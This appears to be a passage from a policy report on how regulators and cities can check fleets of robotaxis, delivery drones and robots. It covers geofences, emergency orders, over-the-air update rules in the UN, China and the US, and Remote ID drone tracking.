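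Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the removal of the locks a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He said there was substantial evidence that they had made flying safer, and he worried most about pilots who didn't know the rules. Four days earlier, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which made the timing look bad. The collision is weak evidence for keeping the locks, though, because they were still in place when it happened. Schulman's argument about uninformed pilots is stronger, since identifying a pilot afterward doesn't prevent a crash.

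DJI had already made the same change in Britain and several European Union countries in 2024. EU rules require many drones to warn pilots about restricted zones but don't require a lock. By contrast, a mandatory Chinese standard, in force since June 2024, requires small civil drones to have electronic fences. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission largely stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025, but this didn't restore the locks on drones that people already owned.

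DJI didn't need a regulator's approval to remove geofencing locks it had maintained for more than a decade. People knew about the change because the company announced it.

### Service areas that need a permit

Robotaxi companies have less freedom on paper. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company to list the areas, road types and conditions in which its cars will drive, and to certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving themselves anywhere else. The company needs approval to add an area or road type, change the hours of operation, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

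Approval to carry passengers in new areas can take months. The California DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. But Waymo could not carry passengers in the new areas until the California Public Utilities Commission approved its updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied on 28 January, San Diego's transit agency protested, and the commission (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

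None of this physically prevents the cars from leaving the area. The certificate describes the software when the company signs it, and the company can later write and install a new version. If Waymo's engineers could extend the boundary the day after an approval, they could presumably have extended it the day before. The DMV can immediately suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting its system's safety, which is a serious penalty for a company that wants to keep operating.

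A service boundary also does little to restrict what the cars do inside it. The company in the example city could park 800 cars outside fire stations and hospitals without any car crossing the geofence.

### Ordering cars out of an area

Since 1 July 2026, California officials have been able to impose a temporary geofence on a company's fleet. Under the state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, police officers, dispatchers and other emergency officials can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies a place by its address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

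The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, so the law doesn't require the area to be empty by then. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside must leave and no more may enter. A company whose cars violate the zone may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Officials set how long the zone lasts and can extend it. An early draft of the DMV's rules would have kept each zone in force until the requesting agency cleared it. SFMTA objected that this would burden dispatchers and firefighters during an emergency, and the final rules let zones expire automatically.

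The best-documented tests took place before the law applied, when San Francisco was sending companies informal "avoid the area" messages. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

During the power cut that December, the city sent messages about a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold. The law now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. That should fix the hold times if companies hire enough staff, but the limit will be harder to meet during a power cut, when many people call at once.

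The Fourth of July jam near the Golden Gate Bridge came three days after the law took effect. A geofencing message might not have helped much, because a car stuck in a crowd can't leave. The law also gives companies 30 business days to tell officials how to send the messages, so a city that first asked on 1 July could have waited until mid-August for an answer.

California has since added a rule that will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1246, a bill on driverless cars, lists civil penalties of $1,000 to $10,000 for obstructing vehicles. If the highest penalty applied to each of the example city's 800 available cars, the company would owe $8 million, or about 17 days' revenue at the earlier estimate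 of $480,000 a day. That should be enough to make a company improve its software, but probably not to stop one that had already decided to blockade a city.

Officials outside California may have no such power. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes a federal bill, announced in July 2026, that would give them a similar process.

These directives work well with a company that wants to cooperate. A company that had sent its cars to block a street could ignore them, since its own software has to carry them out. The law also requires companies to give police and firefighters access to any override inside the car that lets a person move it. An assessor should find out whether the cars have such an override and whether it works when the company refuses to help.

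### The freeway ban as a test

California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, which shows how quickly a regulator can shrink the area where a fleet can drive. Waymo had already stopped using freeways in May that year, after its cars entered closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars and began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

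On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. Waymo could still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

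The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Under the DMV's rules, a company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Waymo's nationwide pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no force. The company told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It may also have wanted to avoid a crash in Texas caused by the same problem that had just led to the California ban. Cruise likewise stopped driverless service nationwide in October 2023, within days of losing its California permits. One state's order can evidently affect a whole fleet when the company has a reputation to protect.

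Both companies obeyed, so neither case shows what would happen if a company refused. If the cars had kept using the freeways, the highway patrol would have had to stop them one by one. The order is still good evidence about milder forms of coercion. A company that quietly threatens a council while planning to stay in business needs to keep its permit, and California showed that the state could withdraw part of a permit in less than a week.

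The public learned of the restriction only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. If Waymo had ignored it during those six days, other drivers who saw a Waymo on the freeway would have had no reason to report it.

### The robot makers' pledge

No permit limits what most walking robots may do, so buyers and neighbors depend largely on the manufacturers' promises. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics published an open letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

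The letter makes a large exception for existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The signatories didn't promise to stop selling unarmed robots to armies or police forces. The pledge also covers only weapons, so a company could use unarmed robots to block a doorway without breaking the pledge.

Nobody enforces the pledge, which created no inspectors or penalties and has no provision for a signatory that withdraws. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale go further by prohibiting customers from using its robots to harm or intimidate people. But that prohibition binds customers, not the company, and only the company can decide to enforce it.

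The signatories' record since then is mixed. Boston Dynamics supported a 2023 Massachusetts bill that would have replaced a promise with a legal ban on most armed robots. Observers identified the armed robot dog from the Chinese army's exercises in Cambodia as a Unitree model, though Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the military. Both could be true, since an army can buy a robot from a distributor, but in that case the pledge did little to prevent the robot from being armed.

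Some signatories have also changed hands, in whole or in part. Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, and a subsidiary of Alphabet, which also owns Google, Waymo and Wing, bought Open Robotics' commercial arm in December 2022. A new owner may honor the promise, but the letter doesn't oblige it to. In February 2025, Google dropped a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons.

Companies that didn't sign differ on military use. Ghost Robotics continued to supply the American military, and Marine special operations troops were testing its robots with rifles in 2024. That year LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms manufacturer, bought a majority stake in the company. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, is developing humanoids for military use, while Figure has said it will keep its humanoids out of the military. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to whether it will arm its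 robots. But a signature gives journalists and customers a clear promise to quote if the company breaks it.

### Three questions for any limit

An assessor can test any of these limits by asking who can lift it, how fast, and who would know.

| Limit | Who can lift it | How fast | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone maker's no-fly lock | the manufacturer | with one update | customers, if they notice or the company tells them |
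| Robotaxi geofence in software | the company | probably within hours | its staff, and anyone who recognizes a car out of place |
| Boundary in a permit | state regulators | months | the public, through official filings |
| Emergency geofence | the officials who set it, or it expires | minutes to hours | dispatchers and crews at the scene |
| Freeway restriction | the DMV | no fixed time | the public, once the DMV announces it |
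| Robot makers' pledge | each signatory | immediately | perhaps nobody until an armed robot appears |
| Bollards outside a fire station | the city | hours, with tools | anyone walking past |

The assessor should ask both who may legally lift the limit and who could lift it in practice. Only the DMV may lift the freeway restriction, but Waymo could send its cars back onto the freeways tomorrow. For the bollards, the two answers are almost the same, because the company can't remove them remotely.

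Outsiders can also make it harder to lift a limit secretly. When San Francisco's airport let Waymo map its roads in 2025, Waymo agreed to supply vehicle tracking data through the airport's own geofence, according to the City of San Francisco. The airport could then see when a car entered, if the data were accurate. The example city could ask for the same arrangement around its fire stations and hospitals, with an automatic alert to dispatchers when more than a few of the company's cars gather there.

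## Who checks over-the-air software updates

A company can remove any limit it keeps in software with its next over-the-air update. European, Japanese and Chinese authorities supervise how carmakers send these updates, but the United States doesn't require a company to show an update to anyone before sending it to cars. Even the stricter authorities mostly check procedures and paperwork, which a company that meant harm could keep in order.

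### One update, from code to car

Suppose the example city's company wants its robotaxis to stop waiting in front of fire hydrants. An engineer changes the code, and a colleague reviews the change. An automated system then builds the update, turning the code into a program the cars can run. After tests in simulation and on the road, the people who hold the signing keys sign the update. The company sends it to perhaps 10 cars, then 100, and finally all 1,000, pausing between stages to look for problems. Each car checks the signature, installs the update while parked and reports the result, which the company logs.

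An outsider could in principle inspect any of these steps, but each inspection would leave something out.

| Step | What an outsider could inspect | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code change and review | the code and the reviewer's comments | a harmful function that looks routine |
| Build | whether the program matches the code | anything harmful in the code itself |
| Signing | who approved the release | whether they understood it |
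| Staged release | how the first cars behave | a function that stays inactive until later |
| Installation | whether each car runs the signed version | what that version does |
| Logging | which cars changed, and when | entries that the company deleted or never made |

An update's signature doesn't stop the company from sending harmful software, because the company holds the signing keys. A staged release catches only mistakes that show up quickly. A company that intended harm could skip the stages, or wait until every car had the update before activating the harmful code.

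### A faulty update in 24,238 Jeeps

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent a software update to some of its plug-in hybrids, and owners soon reported that their cars were losing power on the road. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes it as an infotainment update. The manufacturer told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the new software could disrupt communication between the module that connects the car to the network and the computer that controls the hybrid drive, and that computer could then reset while the car was moving (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, 2025). One owner's car shut off five times within two blocks, according to The Drive's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe owners still waiting for answers* (2025).

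The first reports reached the company that Friday. By Tuesday NHTSA had more than 200 complaints, about one for every 120 vehicles, and it called the company. The company opened an investigation the same day and decided on Thursday that the vehicles had a safety defect. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

Four days is fast for a regulator, but a robotaxi blockade could begin and end in that time. People noticed the fault quickly because it was obvious, it started at once, and thousands of owners could discuss it online. A robotaxi company owns all its cars and receives most of the fault reports itself. If it had hidden a function that did nothing until a chosen date, there would be no faults to report before then.

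The Jeep case is also a reason to be careful with claims that an update can affect only minor systems, like the one Yutong made about its buses after Ruter's test in Norway. Jeep's infotainment update cut the power to the wheels, which the company presumably didn't expect.

### Auditing the manufacturer's process

Japan, European countries and some others use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. United Nations Regulation 155 extends this system to cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 extends it to software updates. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes both regulations as "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved.

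Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, a manufacturer that passes the audit gets a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate. It must also test a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

The manufacturer assesses whether each later update affects a system the authority has approved, such as the steering. If it does, the manufacturer must report the change, and the authority can accept it or require new tests. The manufacturer must also record every update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, and whether it sought approval. A representative signs a declaration that the required processes are in place. The model form in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has spaces for that person's name and position, which could help a prosecutor later.

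A software identification number, known as an RXSWIN, links the software in a car to its approval. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, so the number begins with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own code for the version. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look it up in a register that the manufacturer must keep. The register lists the software each number covers and its checksums, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a file changes its checksum.

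UL, a testing company, advises manufacturers to use a different number for each software version, but the original regulation requires a new number only when a change leads to a new or extended approval. A manufacturer that judged its own update minor could therefore keep the old number, and an inspector who read only the number could not tell that the software had changed.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to tell the "vehicle user" about an update before installing it. This is useful to someone who owns a car. But the definition of a user includes employees of the fleet manager or the manufacturer, so a robotaxi company could meet the requirement by informing its own staff.

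The definition of a software update is fairly broad because it includes changes to a system's settings. A new geofence might count if the company sent it to the cars as part of an update, but an ordinary order to drive to a certain street would not, even if the company sent it to 800 cars.

Governments are still revising the rules. The UN's vehicle standards forum has adopted an amended version of Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Under one paper's interpretation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the new version requires an identification number for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates for the relevant system. That would make changes easier to trace. The same paper proposes dropping a requirement to declare software versions each time they change, because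 manufacturers would already declare them elsewhere.

Countries also disagree about who should do the checking. In March 2026 Germany reported that one country's authority had certified a manufacturer's process while another's had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany wanted the same authority to do both, but Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. Germany's proposal seems better for catching a dishonest company, which could otherwise use different authorities so that none of them examined both the process and the vehicle.

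In June 2026 the forum approved its first rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require audited safety management, continuous monitoring after the cars enter service, and equipment that stores safety data. These records could help investigators reconstruct what a fleet did. However, the drafters left remote assistance for later and also listed system updates as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

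### Filing and permits in China

China goes further by requiring carmakers to tell the government about updates in advance. In February 2025 its industry ministry and its market regulator issued a joint notice that sorts updates into four groups. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's summary, describes what each requires:

- If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the company can install it after filing it with the authorities.
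- If it changes those parameters, the company also needs a permit for the changed product.
- If it concerns autonomous driving functions, the company needs a permit under the rules for approving vehicles.
- If it fixes a defect, the company must follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

The authorities have since added to these rules. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, according to GlobeNewswire's *China and Global Smart Car OTA Industry Report 2025 2026* (2026). On 27 August four ministries began a yearlong inspection campaign. The Next Web (2026) reports that carmakers are no longer allowed to use updates to change a car's technical parameters once officials have sealed the samples for testing. Without this rule, a company could get approval for one version of a car and deliver another.

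The penalties vary widely. CMS notes that the 2025 notice sets no penalties of its own. Under the older recall rules, a company that fails to keep its filed information up to date and ignores an order to correct it can be fined as little as 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). Under the 2026 campaign, a company can have its products suspended from the official catalogue and be stopped from filing new models, which should worry a carmaker much more.

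By the end of 2024, companies had reported 4,047 update campaigns to China's market regulator, covering 486 million vehicle updates, or about 120,000 per campaign, according to 李 (2025), in *两部门发文 加强智能网联汽车产品准入与召回管理*. In February 2026 alone, carmakers updated 1,229 features, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Auto OTA Updates Hit 1,229 in Feb as Pace Moderates* (2026). If an examiner needed a week to study each feature (a guess, and probably a low one for driving software), China would need about 300 full-time examiners to keep up. It seems more likely that officials read the descriptions and investigate a few.

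A filing is still useful because it puts the company's description of the update on record, and investigators can compare that description with what the cars later do. But the rules mainly target carmakers that use updates to hide defects or release unfinished driver assistance. A company that had written a harmful function would leave it out of the filing.

### Self-certification in the United States

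American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale or an update before installation. It can demand information, investigate and order a recall, and manufacturers must report safety defects they find. Jeep's recall shows that this process can work within a week when a fault is obvious.

Tesla's Cybercab is a harder test because it has no steering wheel or pedals, and many federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. A company whose car doesn't meet a standard can ask for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and data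 behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply.

ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reports that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 of the cars. NHTSA estimated that its investigation covered 1,000 vehicles, but described the initial deployment as small. The cars were carrying passengers before the regulator had examined the reasoning behind their certificate. The investigation is about certification, and Tesla can keep changing the cars' software during it.

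Congress has been trying to pass a national driverless-car law since at least 2017, when a bill passed the House but died in the Senate. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe enough. A safety case could describe how a company handles updates, but it presumably wouldn't require anyone outside the company to approve each one. No national driverless-car law seems to have been in force when Tesla launched the Cybercab. NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in September 2025 it announced plans to revise several standards written for human drivers.

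States can add their own conditions, but a service boundary like California's doesn't stop a company from sending its cars new software inside it.

### If the company wrote the harmful update

Suppose the hydrant update also contained a hidden function that made every car ignore firefighters' requests to move, starting on a date the company chose. The engineers involved could review, test, sign and log the update exactly as the company's procedures required, and an auditor would find that the process was well run.

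| | UN regulations | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | the company decides whether it has to report the update | the company files a description, and may need a permit | no outside check |
| Records for investigators | a register of software versions with checksums | official filings | the company's own records and any recall reports |
| An honest mistake | required tests may catch it | required tests may catch it | owners usually notice, and a recall follows |
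| The hidden function | probably missed, unless an employee talks | probably missed, unless examiners test for it or an employee talks | missed until the cars misbehave or an employee talks |

China has the best chance of catching a hidden function before an update is released, because a change to how a car drives itself may need a permit, and officials could test the new version first. But they would find the function only if their tests triggered it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and changed how the cars ran. A function set to activate on a certain date would be even harder to find by driving the car.

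The records required by the UN and China would make it much easier to prove afterward what the company had done. That might deter executives who expect to end up in court, but it would matter less to a company that expected to get what it wanted before anyone examined the records.

### Ways to check the release itself

An independent laboratory could build the update from the company's code and compare its checksum with that of the program in the cars. If the two matched, the laboratory would know that it had the code the cars were running. Regulation 156 already requires the checksums to be kept in a register, but the company would also have to make its builds repeatable, so that the same code always produced an identical file, and let outsiders see its most valuable secrets.

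Somebody would then have to read the code, which is difficult with driving software because much of a robotaxi's behavior comes from neural networks, whose millions of numerical settings come from training. A reviewer can check that the cars have the same settings as the laboratory's copy but can't tell from reading them what the cars will do.

Code escrow is a less intrusive check, in which the company deposits each version of its code with a third party, which opens it only under agreed conditions, such as after an incident or by court order. China may already have something close to this for recalls. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) mentions source code that companies have filed with the market regulator for recall updates, but doesn't make clear how much code they must file. Escrow would preserve evidence that a company might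 otherwise destroy. It wouldn't stop a harmful update unless someone examined the code in time, and a store of many companies' code would be an attractive target for thieves.

A public log of releases would reveal less and cost less. The company would publish the checksum of every update in a log that nobody could edit undetected, and the cars would install only updates listed there. Web browsers already use a similar system to expose false certificates for websites. In the example city, the log would prevent the company from secretly sending special software to the cars near city hall. The company could write an update that removed the check, but that update would also have to appear in the log. Staff at a depot could perhaps still install unlogged software by cable, so inspectors would need to compare the software on a few cars with the log from time to time.

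A log is much more useful if updates are published some time before they are installed. Three days would give a laboratory time to test whether cars with the new software still moved for firefighters and stayed out of closed areas. But a delay also slows repairs. Jeep's manufacturer stopped the power losses by changing what its report calls a "backend policy", apparently on its own servers, while it worked on a permanent fix. If a three-day rule had applied to that change, people would have kept driving cars that could lose power on the highway. Delays are also dangerous for security fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness before the cars are protected.

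Urgent fixes would therefore need an exception, and the company shouldn't be the only one to decide what is urgent. A regulator or an independent laboratory could hold a second signing key and use it to approve an emergency release within an hour or two. That organization would need staff on call day and night, and its key could be stolen too. If it lost the key or went offline during an attack, the whole fleet might have to wait for the fix.

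For a city with one large fleet, the log and a short delay look like the best trade-off, since neither requires the company to hand over its code. They would make it harder for the company to change how its cars respond to police and firefighters, but they wouldn't affect orders that need no new software, such as sending 800 cars to one street.

### Drones and ground robots

Most of these rules cover only road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency's list of vehicles subject to Regulation 156 includes cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles, but not drones or walking robots. UN experts have concluded that delivery robots may need a vehicle category in the future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the example city, the vehicle rules would not cover 700 of the company's 1,700 machines.

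Other rules fill some of the gap, but they don't amount to an outside check on every release. Aviation authorities approve many drone delivery operations, and American restrictions on some foreign-made drones affect which updates those drones can receive. A European Union regulation on machinery, due to apply from January 2027, will require certain machines to keep a record of the safety software that companies install on them.

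A customer can sometimes demand more than the law requires. A hospital that leases humanoid robots could insist on approving each update and testing it first on one robot in an empty ward. The company in the example city owns its robots, so it has no customer who could set these terms. The city would have to write them into a permit.

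## What Remote ID and drone traffic management show the public

A city that can't inspect a company's software can still watch where the company's machines go. This is easier with drones than with cars, because American law requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight. This system, called Remote ID, can help police find a hobbyist who flies too close to an airport, but it is a much weaker check on a company with 200 drones.

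### What the signal contains and how far it carries

A drone sends its Remote ID message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth at least once a second, from takeoff until it shuts down. Under the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the message contains:

- the drone's serial number or a temporary code
- the drone's position, altitude and speed
- the position and altitude of the control station
- the time
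- any emergency, such as a low battery

The Remote ID rule covers nearly all civilian drones heavier than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Owners of older drones can add a module, which the FAA expected to cost about $50, but they must then keep the drone in sight. A delivery drone flies well beyond its pilot's sight, so it needs equipment that the manufacturer built in.

The regulation sets no minimum range for the broadcast. Judge Pillard's opinion in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court ruling on a challenge to the regulation, cites the challenger's estimate of about a mile. Anyone within range can read the message with a phone app, even if the drone is out of sight.

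The example city would need its own receivers to pick up every drone's signal. If it covers 200 square miles, it would need at least 77 receivers in a perfect grid if each has a range of one mile, or about 300 if buildings cut the range to half a mile. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) raised the same problem in its reply to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. DHS wrote that police wouldn't get the full benefit of Remote ID without an extensive network of sensors, and that planning for one was at an early stage.

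The control station's position is probably the most useful part of the Remote ID message when the pilot is standing in a park, because police can walk over and talk to the pilot. But a delivery company's control station may be an office in another state.

### Who can link a drone to its owner

A drone's Remote ID message doesn't include its owner's name. The FAA's register links serial numbers to owners, but the public can't search it. In January 2024, police who wanted an owner's name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped with drug smuggling cases and typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said having to do this would significantly delay their response. The local agencies knew little about Remote ID. GAO's sample was small and doesn't represent all police, but 48 hours is too long to wait when a drone will land in 20 minutes.

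Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built DiSCVR, an interface that lets authorized users look up registrations. In March the FAA showed police at a conference how to use an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. DHS had expected to finish its own app for police by the end of August 2025, but GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and lists the matter as unresolved. The Justice Department chose not to take part in DiSCVR and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data.

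There seems to be no reliable national figure for how many drones comply with the Remote ID rule. When the rule took effect for pilots in September 2023, the FAA admitted that many would find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time and held off on penalties until March 2024. A delivery company is more likely to comply than a hobbyist because it needs the FAA's permission to stay in business.

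Looking up a drone's owner is also less useful when the owner is a company, because its drones usually look alike and most people in the city would know whose they are. Police who saw 40 of them over a demonstration would want to know what they were doing there, which the register doesn't show.

### Why the privacy challenge failed

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns a drone shop, asked the court to strike down the rule because it amounted to constant tracking without a warrant. The court refused in July 2022. Pillard reasoned that a drone flight outdoors is hardly a private activity, and gave three further reasons why the rule didn't authorize unlawful surveillance:

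- It required drones to carry the equipment but didn't tell police to monitor them.
- The flights were short, the signal was local, and the FAA had no plans to store the messages.
- Only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, and only for aviation safety and security.

The last reason is weaker now because in September 2023 the FAA changed its privacy notice so that it could share owners' details with police investigating any violation of law. The court had left room for later challenges to particular uses of the data.

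The court upheld the Remote ID rule partly because nobody keeps a central record, but a city that wants to use the messages to check on a company needs a record to tell whether today's flights are unusual. If the example city stored every message its receivers picked up, it would also be tracking hobbyists, and one of them might bring the kind of case the court left open.

The city could avoid most of this problem by storing only messages from the company's 200 serial numbers. It would probably have to make disclosing those numbers a condition of permission to build drone bases, because the FAA claims exclusive authority over flight safety but generally leaves land use to local governments. The company's customers would still lose some privacy, since a log of flights from a pharmacy would show which homes had received medicine. Rounding each delivery point to the nearest few blocks would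 help.

### Systems that report over the internet

The FAA originally proposed requiring drones to report over the internet as well, usually through a mobile network, to a service provider. An official could then have seen a whole fleet on one screen without installing any receivers. The FAA dropped this requirement in its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), because of the cost and because drones would have depended on an internet connection. Commenters had also worried about hackers. The FAA considered broadcasting sufficient "for the time being", given the kinds of flights it then allowed.

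Rules differ elsewhere. Japan has required most drones to broadcast identifying information since June 2022. China requires drones to report it to a government platform, and smaller ones to broadcast it as well. The European Union requires many drones to broadcast it and also requires internet reporting in certain areas, called U-space.

U-space is airspace where drones must use a set of digital services. The EU rules have applied since January 2023, but each country decides where to create U-space, and most have been slow to do so. Before a flight, the drone operator sends its flight plan to a certified service provider. The provider checks the plan against airspace restrictions and other drones' plans, then authorizes or rejects the flight. During the flight, the drone reports its position, and the provider warns the operator about nearby traffic. The provider also shares the drone's identity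 and position with the authorities and other providers, and makes some of this information public. It must keep its operational records for at least 30 days.

Internet reporting would give an official a much better view of a fleet than scattered receivers do, but the reports pass through the operator's or its provider's systems, where someone could delay or alter them. A broadcast reaches the listener directly from the drone, but it isn't necessarily trustworthy, because the company's software generates the message and the FAA dropped its proposed cybersecurity requirements along with internet reporting.

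### How American drone traffic management works

Air traffic controllers don't direct most delivery drones. Their operators use drone traffic management to share where they plan to fly and keep their drones apart. Wing and Zipline have done this in the same airspace around Dallas since the FAA authorized it in 2024.

Before a flight, the operator's traffic service reserves the blocks of airspace the drone will pass through, each for a certain time. A shared directory shows which other services have flights planned in the area, and the services exchange the details directly. If two plans conflict, the later one normally has to change. The service then checks that the drone stays inside its reserved blocks and alerts the other services if it doesn't.

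Drone traffic management services hold the detailed flight plans, and the FAA can ask for them. A resident can't look up why a drone is overhead, and a city official would probably have to ask the company.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published on 7 August 2025, would turn these arrangements into a standard system for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which companies now make under individual approvals. Delivery companies with up to 100 active drones could operate under a relatively simple permit. The company in the example city has 200, so it would need a certificate and face closer supervision. The FAA would also certify the companies that provide traffic services.

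The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, notes exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in early 2026. A later GAO report found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

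Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed the deadline and that the rule was still under review the next day. The delay matters for outside checks because the FAA told GAO in May that the final rule would settle how to provide live, networked drone data and who would be responsible for it.

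### When the operator also runs the traffic service

A large drone company may not need an outside traffic service. Wing developed its own traffic management software and offers an app that helps other pilots get permission to fly. EU rules let a drone operator provide its own traffic service if it gets a certificate, and the American proposal would allow something similar. Wing's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, so in some cities one corporate group could run the robotaxis, the delivery drones and the drones' traffic service.

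There are good reasons to allow this, since the company knows its drones better than anyone and a separate provider would add cost and another possible point of failure. But if the city suspected the company of misusing its drones, the company itself would hold the best record of their flights. Other services would have only the plans they had exchanged with it, which might be very few in a city with no other large operator.

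The company could also use the traffic service to put pressure on others. It would see some of its competitors' plans, and if they depended on its service, it could delay their flights. A hospital whose drones used the same service might keep losing slots for its blood deliveries. Certification could require equal treatment, but someone outside the company would have to compare waiting times to check for it.

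The example city could ask the company to send a copy of each drone's flight plan to an independent provider at takeoff. The company could still file a false plan, but it couldn't rewrite it after an incident.

### What the receivers would miss

If the example city installed its receivers, they would pick up about 3,200 flights a day, nearly all of them deliveries. The table shows what they would record if the company did something other than make deliveries.

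| What the company does | What the receivers record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flies drones over a demonstration | many drones in an unusual place | whether they are filming, threatening people or avoiding bad weather |
| Replaces a parcel with something dangerous | an ordinary delivery | the cargo |
| Stops delivering to one district | fewer flights there | whether the cause is a fault, low demand or a decision |
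| Turns off the broadcasts | nothing | the flights |
| Sends false positions | flights in the wrong places | where the drones are |

Remote ID would be most useful in the first case. Even there, the company could say it had moved the drones for safety, and the city would need other evidence to disprove this.

The rule forbids operators from turning off the Remote ID signal, and a pilot whose equipment fails must land as soon as practicable. But a company that makes its own drones could change the software that sends the signal, as it could with a geofence.

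If the receivers detect no signal, the drones may be on the ground, out of range or flying without broadcasting. The lack of a signal is informative only if someone is also watching with other sensors, such as radar, cameras or microphones. A drone that appears on radar but sends no message is suspicious. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID could similarly help them separate registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose.

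That sorting could work in the company's favor, because its drones would be registered, send the required messages and fly over the city every day. A security team looking for unfamiliar drones would learn to ignore them.

### Scooters as a model for cars and robots

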